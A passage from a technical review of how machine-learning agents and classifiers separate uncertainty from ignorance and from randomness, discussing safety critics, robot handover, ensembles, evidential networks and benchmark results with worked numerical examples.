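|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67%, 270 | 52%, 450 | 71%, 56 |
| High risk, ordinary critic | 75%, 220 | 61%, 358 | 68%, 35 |
| High risk, SEVI's critic | 77%, 234 | 63%, 360 | 66%, 32 |
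| High risk or high epistemic uncertainty | 81%, 154 | 67%, 310 | 83%, 15 |

The USB figures come from three sessions of three hours each per method on a real robot. Adding the uncertainty threshold reduced unsafe events on all three tasks and raised the success rate. Handing over based on uncertainty alone led to more unsafe events in total than handing over based on risk alone. A well-understood danger has low epistemic uncertainty, so a robot that hands over only when that uncertainty is high would continue into it.

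The uncertainty estimate comes from a single network, whose output can be rewritten as

epistemic variance = expected noise / amount of evidence

where the network itself predicts both quantities. Shithil and Liu confirmed that the estimate falls as the network trains on more examples from one failure region. But it also depends on noise. With evidence of 10, noise of 2 gives a variance of 0.2 and noise of 8 gives 0.8, and only the second exceeds the USB threshold of 0.45. This makes statistical sense, because an average is harder to estimate from noisy data. It also means that the robot hands over more readily where outcomes are random, until it has gathered enough evidence. The experiments did not include a threshold on total uncertainty, so they support paying attention to ignorance as well as risk but do not measure the benefit of separating ignorance from noise.

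The critic still missed many failures in unfamiliar conditions, detecting 57% of unsafe USB runs with new cable layouts or distracting objects, compared with 82% in conditions like those in training. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) illustrates the cause with a Jenga-playing robot whose training data include few of the ways the tower can fall.

The recovery policy has a similar weakness. It takes over when the robot is somewhere unfamiliar, and the recorded recoveries may not show what to do there. Its training rewards low predicted risk and ignores the uncertainty of that prediction. Shithil and Liu acknowledge that their system cannot guarantee zero violations. The navigation robot that switches to standard collision avoidance near people depends on its fallback in the same way.

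### Reducing caution where the critic has data

Safety critics can also be too cautious. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) applies the idea behind conservative Q-learning to costs, raising the estimated danger of actions that the current policy favors and lowering it for recorded ones. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that this can inflate the estimates so broadly that the agent can no longer tell which direction leads to safety. Their critic varies the strength of the adjustment:

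Weight = log(1 + u) × (2 if the predicted cost is above average, otherwise 1)

The score u measures how strongly a record would affect the critic's parameters compared with the other records in the same training batch. In a simplified case, a record that resembles 99 others has a score of about 0.01, and one that resembles none has a score of 0.5, so the unusual record gets about 41 times the weight.

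The recorded costs don't enter u directly, so a familiar gamble can have a low score even if its results vary widely. In that respect u measures ignorance, but it measures how rare a record is within a batch, not how much data the agent has. If one record in a hundred is unusual, it stays unusual no matter how many batches the agent collects.

The published formula may also contain a sign error. It raises the estimated cost of the recorded action and lowers the estimated cost of randomly chosen alternatives, while the earlier method does the opposite.

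After each update, the method selects the records with the highest scores and moves their estimated costs towards those of similar records where the critic's uncertainty is low. This reduces the measured uncertainty without any new observations. It works if danger varies smoothly, but it could hide an isolated hazard surrounded by safe ground.

The table gives the average reward and cost per episode, where a lower cost means fewer or milder violations.

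| Task | No safety critic | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Bethell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaches a goal, few hazards | 6.57, 1.05 | 6.60, 1.02 | 6.56, 1.03 | 6.55, 0.96 |
| Car reaches a goal, more hazards | 8.74, 5.36 | 7.54, 5.65 | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| Car presses buttons, few hazards | 6.20, 9.50 | 5.12, 5.96 | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.38, 6.01 |
| Car presses buttons, more hazards | 7.51, 10.30 | 2.48, 4.04 | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.69, 6.32 |
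| Robot arm reaches a point | −4.36, 8.19 | 1.98, 3.18 | −1.53, 3.91 | 3.92, 3.20 |
| Running robot with a speed limit | 5.71, 21.82 | 3.19, 0.32 | 4.13, 2.71 | 3.76, 0.20 |

The new method earned more reward than the conservative critic on four of the six tasks and had lower costs on five, though several differences are small relative to the variation between results. Bethell and colleagues claim about 40% fewer violations, citing the easier button task, where the cost fell by 37% compared with an agent that had no safety critic. The conservative critic had an even lower cost on that task but earned less reward. The method's clearest benefit is therefore better performance at a similar level of safety.

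A high uncertainty score does not show that an action is dangerous. *BCPPO* (2026) makes this point about disagreement between safety critics, which can reflect limited data or unstable training.

### When asking is worth the cost

Asking can waste a mentor's time if the trigger is total uncertainty. With the original payoffs of 0 and 10, actions A and B both have a variance of 25. Suppose an agent asks whenever the variance exceeds 20. It asks about B only once, because a mentor who knows B's payoff removes the uncertainty. It asks about A before every try, even though the mentor can't predict the coin either. If each question deducts 0.1 points, the agent wastes 100 points over 1,000 tries of A.

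*The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) avoids conflating ignorance with randomness by having an agent ask where its belief about a probability has the highest variance. If the agent considers every bias of a coin equally likely, this variance is 0.083. After 49 heads and 49 tails it is 0.0025, although the forecast for the next flip is 50% in both cases.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) calls uncertainty about facts epistemic and uncertainty about the user's preferences aleatoric. Its agent looks up the facts and asks the user about the preferences. But the agent can learn a user's choice of color by asking, so uncertainty about that choice is epistemic in the usual sense. A designer who took "aleatoric" to mean irreducible might remove the questions that only the user can answer. Kirchhof and colleagues discuss a view that uncertainty about what a user wants is reducible until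 the chatbot stops asking, and irreducible after that.

Even useful questions take up someone's time. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the agent a fixed number of questions. The agent uses its epistemic uncertainty to decide whether to ask a teacher, reuse what it has learned from earlier advice, or follow its own policy. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) adds that the decision should depend on the stakes, since an agent can reasonably try a reversible action when it is too uncertain to take an irreversible one.

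High stakes can also justify handing over when the agent has all the relevant knowledge. If a surgical robot knows that a procedure fails 5% of the time when it operates and 1% of the time when a surgeon does, the surgeon should operate. The surgeon cannot predict the outcome any better than the robot can, but is more likely to succeed.

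## How well current methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty

An agent needs separate estimates of ignorance and randomness to ask for help only when it would learn something from the answer. These estimates can be calculated exactly for actions A and B, but practical methods for neural networks only approximate them. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on photographs and tables of data, and much less often on agents.

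### How engineers compute the split

A common method is to train several networks, each predicting a mean and a variance. Suppose three networks forecast how long a delivery robot will take to cross a campus. Their means are 20, 23 and 26 minutes, and their variances are 4, 4 and 7. By the law of total variance, the aleatoric part is the average of the variances, which is 5. The epistemic part is the variance of the means, (9 + 0 + 9)/3, which is 6, and the total is 11. With so few networks, the epistemic estimate is rough. It also tends to be too low, because the means lie closer to their own average than to the average over all plausible networks. Dividing by two instead of three corrects this bias and gives 9.

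For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pedestrian will stop, engineers usually split the entropy of the forecast into a part due to randomness (aleatoric) and a part due to ignorance (epistemic). The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library, does this with ten networks. Suppose three networks put the chance of stopping at 90%, 50% and 10%. Their average forecast is 50%, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The entropies of the three forecasts average 0.65 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.35 bits are epistemic.

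De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) explain a built-in limit of the entropy split in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. The two parts cannot total more than 1 bit for a yes-or-no question, so when one is at its maximum the other must be zero. If all three networks forecast 50% for an unfamiliar pedestrian, the formula gives 1 bit of chance and no ignorance, the same result as for a coin after thousands of recorded flips.

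An evidential network needs no ensemble. It predicts an outcome and the amount of evidence behind the prediction, much like the safety critic in SEVI. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, used a version that measures evidence by how densely the training data fill the region around the current state. It combines the network's estimate with a prior guess:

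Combined estimate = (prior weight × prior guess + evidence × network's estimate) / (prior weight + evidence)

With a prior weight of 1, a prior guess of 0 and a network estimate of 10, the output is 9.9 when the evidence is 99 and about 0.1 when the evidence is 0.01. Far from the data, the output returns to the prior instead of extrapolating. The noise estimate also returns to its prior, so in unfamiliar states it reflects the designer's assumption rather than the agent's observations.

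These methods usually assume that chance has a simple shape, such as a bell curve. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) allows for more complicated randomness by feeding the network a random number along with its usual inputs. Changing the random number while holding the network's weights fixed shows how much uncertainty comes from chance, and changing the weights shows how much comes from ignorance. In one test, each outcome followed one of two curves with equal probability. The network learned both curves, and its estimate of ignorance generally rose where the data were sparse.

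### Early experiments with separate weights

Depeweg and colleagues used these networks to plan for the industrial benchmark, a simulator with features of real industrial systems. The 30,000 steps of data came from a policy that kept two of the controls near the middle of their range, so the data missed much of the system's behavior. For each candidate policy, the researchers drew 50 networks and simulated 25 runs with each. Averaging each network's 25 runs removes most of the randomness, and the standard deviation of the 50 averages measures ignorance. But some randomness remains in the averages. If randomness has a variance of 100 and ignorance a variance of 4, the averages have a variance of 4 + 100/25, or 8, so half of that variance comes from randomness.

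A penalty on the measure of ignorance and a penalty on the total standard deviation both raised the average cost as they grew stronger. For a given cost, however, policies trained with the ignorance penalty performed closer to the model's predictions than those trained with the other penalty.

A penalty on ignorance alone gives randomness a weight of zero. A designer with separate estimates of ignorance and randomness could choose any other weight, which a single penalty on total uncertainty does not allow. Depeweg and colleagues (2018) also used the separate estimates to decide which data to collect next. They found informative points this way even where the noise varied or the outcomes followed two separate patterns.

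*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that learns the values of its actions by trial and error. Its networks predict quantiles of the return, which are the values that the return stays below 10% of the time, 20% of the time and so on. Ignorance inflates the spread of one network's quantiles, so the spread is an unreliable measure of chance. Suppose an action always returns 5, and each estimated quantile has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. The quantiles then have a variance of about 4, even though the return isn't random.

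Their solution is to train two networks and compare them:

Epistemic variance = half the average squared difference between matching quantiles

Aleatoric variance = covariance between the two networks' quantiles

Independent errors cancel out of the covariance on average, so in the example the estimate of chance averages to zero. Clements and colleagues prove that both estimates are correct on average, but a single pair of networks can be far off. With no data on action B, each network might predict 0 for every quantile or 10 for every quantile. The epistemic estimate is then 0 if the two networks match and 50 if they don't, which averages to the correct 25.

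The quantile method also divides variance differently from the law of total variance. Suppose an agent does not know whether an action's reward is always 5 or is set to 0 or 10 by a fair coin flip, and thinks the two possibilities equally likely. The mean reward is 5 in both cases, so the law of total variance counts the whole variance of 12.5 as chance. The quantile method counts half of it as ignorance, because the agent does not know how widely the rewards vary.

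The agent that Clements and colleagues tested subtracts a multiple of the aleatoric standard deviation from each action's value, then adds a random amount whose typical size grows with the epistemic estimate. It therefore avoids randomness and explores what it does not know. They tested it on a ten-square grid where a path along a cliff returns 4.8 on average and a safe path always returns 4. On the cliff path, wind knocks the agent off the ledge with a probability of 5%. Two risk-averse versions of the agent both learned to take the safe path, but the version that used the spread of a single network's quantiles overestimated the randomness, took longer to settle on the safe path and fell more often while learning. This is direct evidence, though only from a small grid, that treating ignorance as randomness can make a learning agent less safe.

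On five simplified Atari games, the agent clearly outperformed three standard algorithms. The agent ran without its aversion to chance, so the games tested only the epistemic estimate. That estimate covers only the target of the next update, not the whole future return, so an action that leads to unfamiliar states several steps later can look familiar.

A composite risk measure penalizes both kinds of uncertainty by applying one risk measure inside another. *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) uses an ensemble whose members each learn a distribution of returns. An inner risk measure such as CVaR scores each member's distribution to account for randomness, and an outer risk measure combines the scores to account for ignorance. Replacing the outer measure with a plain average gives the additive combination used in earlier work.

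Nesting risk measures makes the objective more cautious. Suppose an action always pays 10 under one model and pays 0 or 10 with equal probability under another, and both models are equally likely. The predictive distribution gives a 25% chance of 0, so its CVaR at α = 1/2 is 5. A composite measure with α = 1/2 at both levels first scores the two models at 10 and 0, then keeps the worse half of the models, for a score of 0. The designer can relax either level independently, the flexibility that Rigter and colleagues wanted for 1R2R. Eriksson and colleagues report better risk-sensitive performance than earlier algorithms.

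### The ImageNet benchmark

Separate weights are useful only if the estimates of ignorance and randomness measure different things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each of twelve methods, including ensembles, dropout and evidential networks, they split the entropy of every prediction into the two estimates and compared how these ranked the photographs. The rank correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, eleven of the twelve methods had correlations of 0.93 or more.

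Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also underrepresented in ImageNet, which makes the networks more ignorant about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the formulas.

Pairing two unrelated estimators worked better. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a photograph is from the training data, was the best at detecting artificially corrupted photographs, and its estimates were unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about a photograph's label. The uncertainty of an ordinary network matched annotators' disagreement about as well as most methods did. The correlation between the two estimators was only 0.15.

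Both halves of this pair have limits. The Mahalanobis method was trained on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the researchers made the corruptions one level stronger. Nearly all methods had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46 with annotators' disagreement, so the aleatoric half, though distinct from the epistemic half, is weak.

### Why correlation alone proves little

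In their reply, de Jong and colleagues point out that two correct estimates must correlate whenever the true quantities do. Exact measurements of height and weight also correlate, so correlation alone does not show that a method is faulty. They also show that it is not enough for each estimate to rise with its own source of uncertainty, because a method that returned the total uncertainty as both estimates would pass that test without separating anything.

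Their alternative is to change one source at a time. In one experiment, they train networks on between 1% and 100% of a dataset. Ignorance should fall as the data grow, and chance should stay the same. In the other, they randomly swap between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which adds chance and should leave ignorance nearly unchanged. They use the networks' error rate to track how much of each source they have added. The final score averages four errors:

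- how far the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and added chance is from 1
- how far the correlation between the epistemic estimate and added ignorance is from 1
- how far the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and added ignorance is from 0
- how far the correlation between the epistemic estimate and added chance is from 0

A perfect method scores 0. By this formula, a method that reports the same number for both kinds of uncertainty scores 0.5, provided that number does not fall as errors rise. Averaged over four datasets, methods based on the entropy split scored between 0.36 and 0.46, only slightly better than no separation. An alternative that predicts a variance for each category's score did worse, scoring between 0.51 and 0.73.

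The results on ImageNet were more encouraging. For an ensemble trained from scratch, the entropy split scored 0.25. The epistemic estimate followed added ignorance almost perfectly and had a correlation of only 0.015 with added chance. The aleatoric estimate followed added chance, but its correlation with added ignorance also had a magnitude of 0.947. An agent that penalizes only ignorance could use such an ensemble, but an agent meant to penalize only chance would also penalize ignorance.

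De Jong and colleagues got a worse score when they fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on CIFAR-10 (0.55) than when they trained networks from scratch (0.33). The copies disagreed little, and their epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with the amount of added randomness. Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may partly explain the high correlations they found. The effect of pretraining also matters for reward models, because developers often build an ensemble on one pretrained language model.

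These experiments measure averages over a dataset. An agent choosing an action needs the split between ignorance and randomness for one particular state, and a method can be right on average but wrong for that state.

### Tests against a known answer

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 methods on individual predictions across 312 tasks. The tasks use the inputs of 13 real datasets, but their outcomes come from random functions with known noise, so it is possible to calculate how uncertain a learner with that data should be. Ignorance was generally harder to estimate than randomness. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for ignorance and from 0.42 to 0.86 for randomness.

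In these tasks, the true values of the two kinds of uncertainty had a correlation of 0.42, which supports de Jong and colleagues' point. For all but one method, the correlation between the two estimates was at most 0.15 above the true figure, and for ordinary ensembles it was slightly below. Merged estimates thus seem to be less of a problem in numerical forecasting than the ImageNet benchmark suggested, though Wizgall and colleagues did not test classification. Methods that separated the two estimates well were not necessarily accurate.

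Most methods failed to account for their own systematic errors, which was their main weakness. Suppose the true values consistent with the data have a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, and an ensemble of overly simple networks predicts 8. The ensemble's expected squared error from ignorance is 1 + 3², or 10. But if its members all make the same mistake, their predictions may have a variance of only 1. A penalty on that variance would then be a tenth of what it should be.

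The two most accurate methods used Gaussian processes. One, SNGP, places a Gaussian process on top of a neural network and constrains the network so that different inputs stay apart in its internal representation. SNGP's estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with true ignorance, compared with 0.38 for a similar method without the constraint. Unconstrained networks can map an unfamiliar input onto the same internal features as a familiar one, and later calculations then cannot distinguish the two. The constraint also helped other single-network methods, but not ensembles.

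### Why noise estimates fail far from the data

The noise in an action's payoff is harder to learn than the average. One trial gives some idea of the average but none of the spread, because a payoff of 10 could come from a coin flip or from an action that always pays 10. Even after ten trials with normally distributed outcomes, an estimate of the variance has a typical error of 47%. With no trials, the network extrapolates a noise level from other situations, and nothing in its training corrects that estimate.

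Errors in the estimate of randomness vary in direction. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which networks that forecast numbers output the same noise level for all unfamiliar inputs. Classifiers tend to spread their probabilities more evenly on unfamiliar inputs, which raises their estimate of randomness. In the experiments of de Jong and colleagues, networks trained on little data usually gave lower estimates of randomness than those trained on all of it. A designer therefore can't fix the problem by scaling every estimate up or down.

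A safety objective depends on the estimate of randomness in unfamiliar situations. An agent that penalizes only randomness may detect none on an unfamiliar road. An agent that penalizes only ignorance can make a similar mistake if it calculates ignorance by subtracting randomness from total uncertainty, as the entropy split does. If its networks all give even odds on that road, the result is zero and the agent applies no penalty.

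Whether an estimator detects an unfamiliar input also depends on how the input differs from the training data. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on chemical measurements of white wines, then tested whether the epistemic estimates were higher for red wines. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, several Gaussian-process methods scored about 0.98, and the ensemble scored 0.97. This test was easy because most red wines have measurements far from those of white wines. When the researchers compared only wines at similar distances from the training data, the ensemble scored highest, at 0.67, and the two most accurate methods from the main test fell to 0.55 and 0.53. A classifier trained to tell the wines apart scored 0.95, which shows that the measurements contain enough information to distinguish them.

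### Four requirements for agents that learn by acting

An agent's choices determine what data it gets, so its uncertainty estimates have to work during training as well as afterwards. Charpentier and colleagues propose four requirements concerning how the estimates change and what happens when the agent explores by sampling. In this kind of exploration, the agent draws one plausible value for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. The draws can be based on the agent's ignorance or on the estimated randomness of outcomes.

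The researchers tested four methods on three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Deep kernel learning, which combines a neural network with Gaussian processes, gives no separate estimate of randomness, so it could not meet the requirements that compare the two ways of sampling.

| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
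| Ignorance falls as the agent trains in one environment | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sampling from ignorance learns faster than sampling from chance | Yes | Yes | No estimate of chance | Yes |
| Ignorance is higher in very different environments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling from ignorance works better after training | Yes | Yes | No estimate of chance | Yes |

Ensembles failed to meet the requirement on training, which is a serious problem for safety-motivated objectives. Their epistemic estimates rose or failed to settle as the agent gained experience, so a penalty based on them might never fade. Ensembles did much better on photographs, perhaps because the right answers there stay fixed, while a learning agent's targets change with its own value estimates.

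The evidential network met all four requirements, but the tests were easy. The "very different" environments were pure random noise, which does not resemble a balancing pole. Detection was harder when the researchers instead disturbed the agent's actions, and none of the methods has a guarantee for that case.

None of the four requirements tests whether the aleatoric estimate matches the real randomness of the environment. Sampling from ignorance would beat sampling from chance even if the estimate of chance were meaningless, because random draws that carry no information lead to poor choices. A method could therefore meet all four requirements and still be useless for an objective that takes chance into account.

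### Choosing an estimator for the task

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that designers should start from what they want an uncertainty estimate to do, and pay less attention to whether it is called "aleatoric" or "epistemic". They describe a classifier that first checks whether an input is too far from the training data, then checks how uncertain its prediction is, and can decline to answer based on either check. It never needs to divide total uncertainty into two parts. They accept that the two terms remain useful during training, especially for deciding which data to collect.

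*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) used one set of photographs to compare the usual tests of epistemic uncertainty estimates, including detecting out-of-distribution inputs, choosing which examples to label next, and identifying predictions that a better model would improve. Estimation methods ranked differently across these tasks, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

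Even when we start from the task, some tasks depend on distinguishing ignorance from randomness. A drone that slows down near anything unfamiliar only has to determine whether its data cover the situation, and a distance measure may be enough for that. But an agent deciding whether another trial of B is worthwhile has to estimate whether the trial would change its forecast. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can't provide that estimate, because a coin can look unfamiliar even when another toss wouldn't change the forecast of how it lands.

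Recording randomness directly, where possible, can help separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic estimates were related to the model's mistakes, while the aleatoric estimates were nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. The aleatoric estimates tracked disagreement between people only when the dataset's labels recorded it. Developers of reward models could keep every annotator's answer instead of only the majority's. An agent could record randomness by repeating an action in the same state, if it has a simulator or can do so safely.

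### What a designer can rely on

The table lists the clearest results for each type of estimator.

| Estimator | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Followed ignorance and ignored added chance on ImageNet, when trained from scratch (de Jong and colleagues) | Did not fall as an agent trained (Charpentier and colleagues) |
| Evidential network that measures data density | Met all four requirements for learning agents (Charpentier and colleagues) | Its entropy split did not separate the two sources on ImageNet (Mucsányi and colleagues) |
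| Evidential network that predicts its own evidence | Identified its own mistakes on ImageNet (Mucsányi and colleagues) | Among the worst at estimating known ignorance (Wizgall and colleagues) |
| Distance from the training data | Detected corrupted photographs and ignored annotators' disagreement (Mucsányi and colleagues) | Could not identify mistakes on familiar photographs (Mucsányi and colleagues) |
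| Gaussian process on a constrained network | Among the best at estimating both known ignorance and known chance (Wizgall and colleagues) | Barely noticed red wines at the same distance as white ones (Wizgall and colleagues) |

An ensemble trained from scratch is a reasonable first choice for a fixed dataset, as long as its members are flexible enough not to share errors. For an agent that keeps learning, the evidential network that measures data density has the best record, though only on three small tasks. No estimate of randomness has a good record far from the training data.

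A policy in training selects inputs that fool the estimator, but most of these tests use inputs that were not selected this way. In offline learning, the penalties that Lu and colleagues studied tracked the model's errors less well once a policy had exploited them. The benchmarks with known answers have no such policy, and they score single predictions, whereas an agent's ignorance about one step carries over into every later one. It is also unknown how well any of these methods separates a little ignorance from heavy noise over a long task. A merged penalty on the total standard deviation is least sensitive to ignorance in that case.

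A designer with a simulator can at least repeat de Jong and colleagues' two experiments on the agent. Collecting ten times as much data about an action should shrink its ignorance penalty, and adding a coin flip to the payoff of a well-known action should leave that action's ignorance penalty nearly unchanged. If either check fails, the agent's estimate of ignorance is measuring something other than ignorance.
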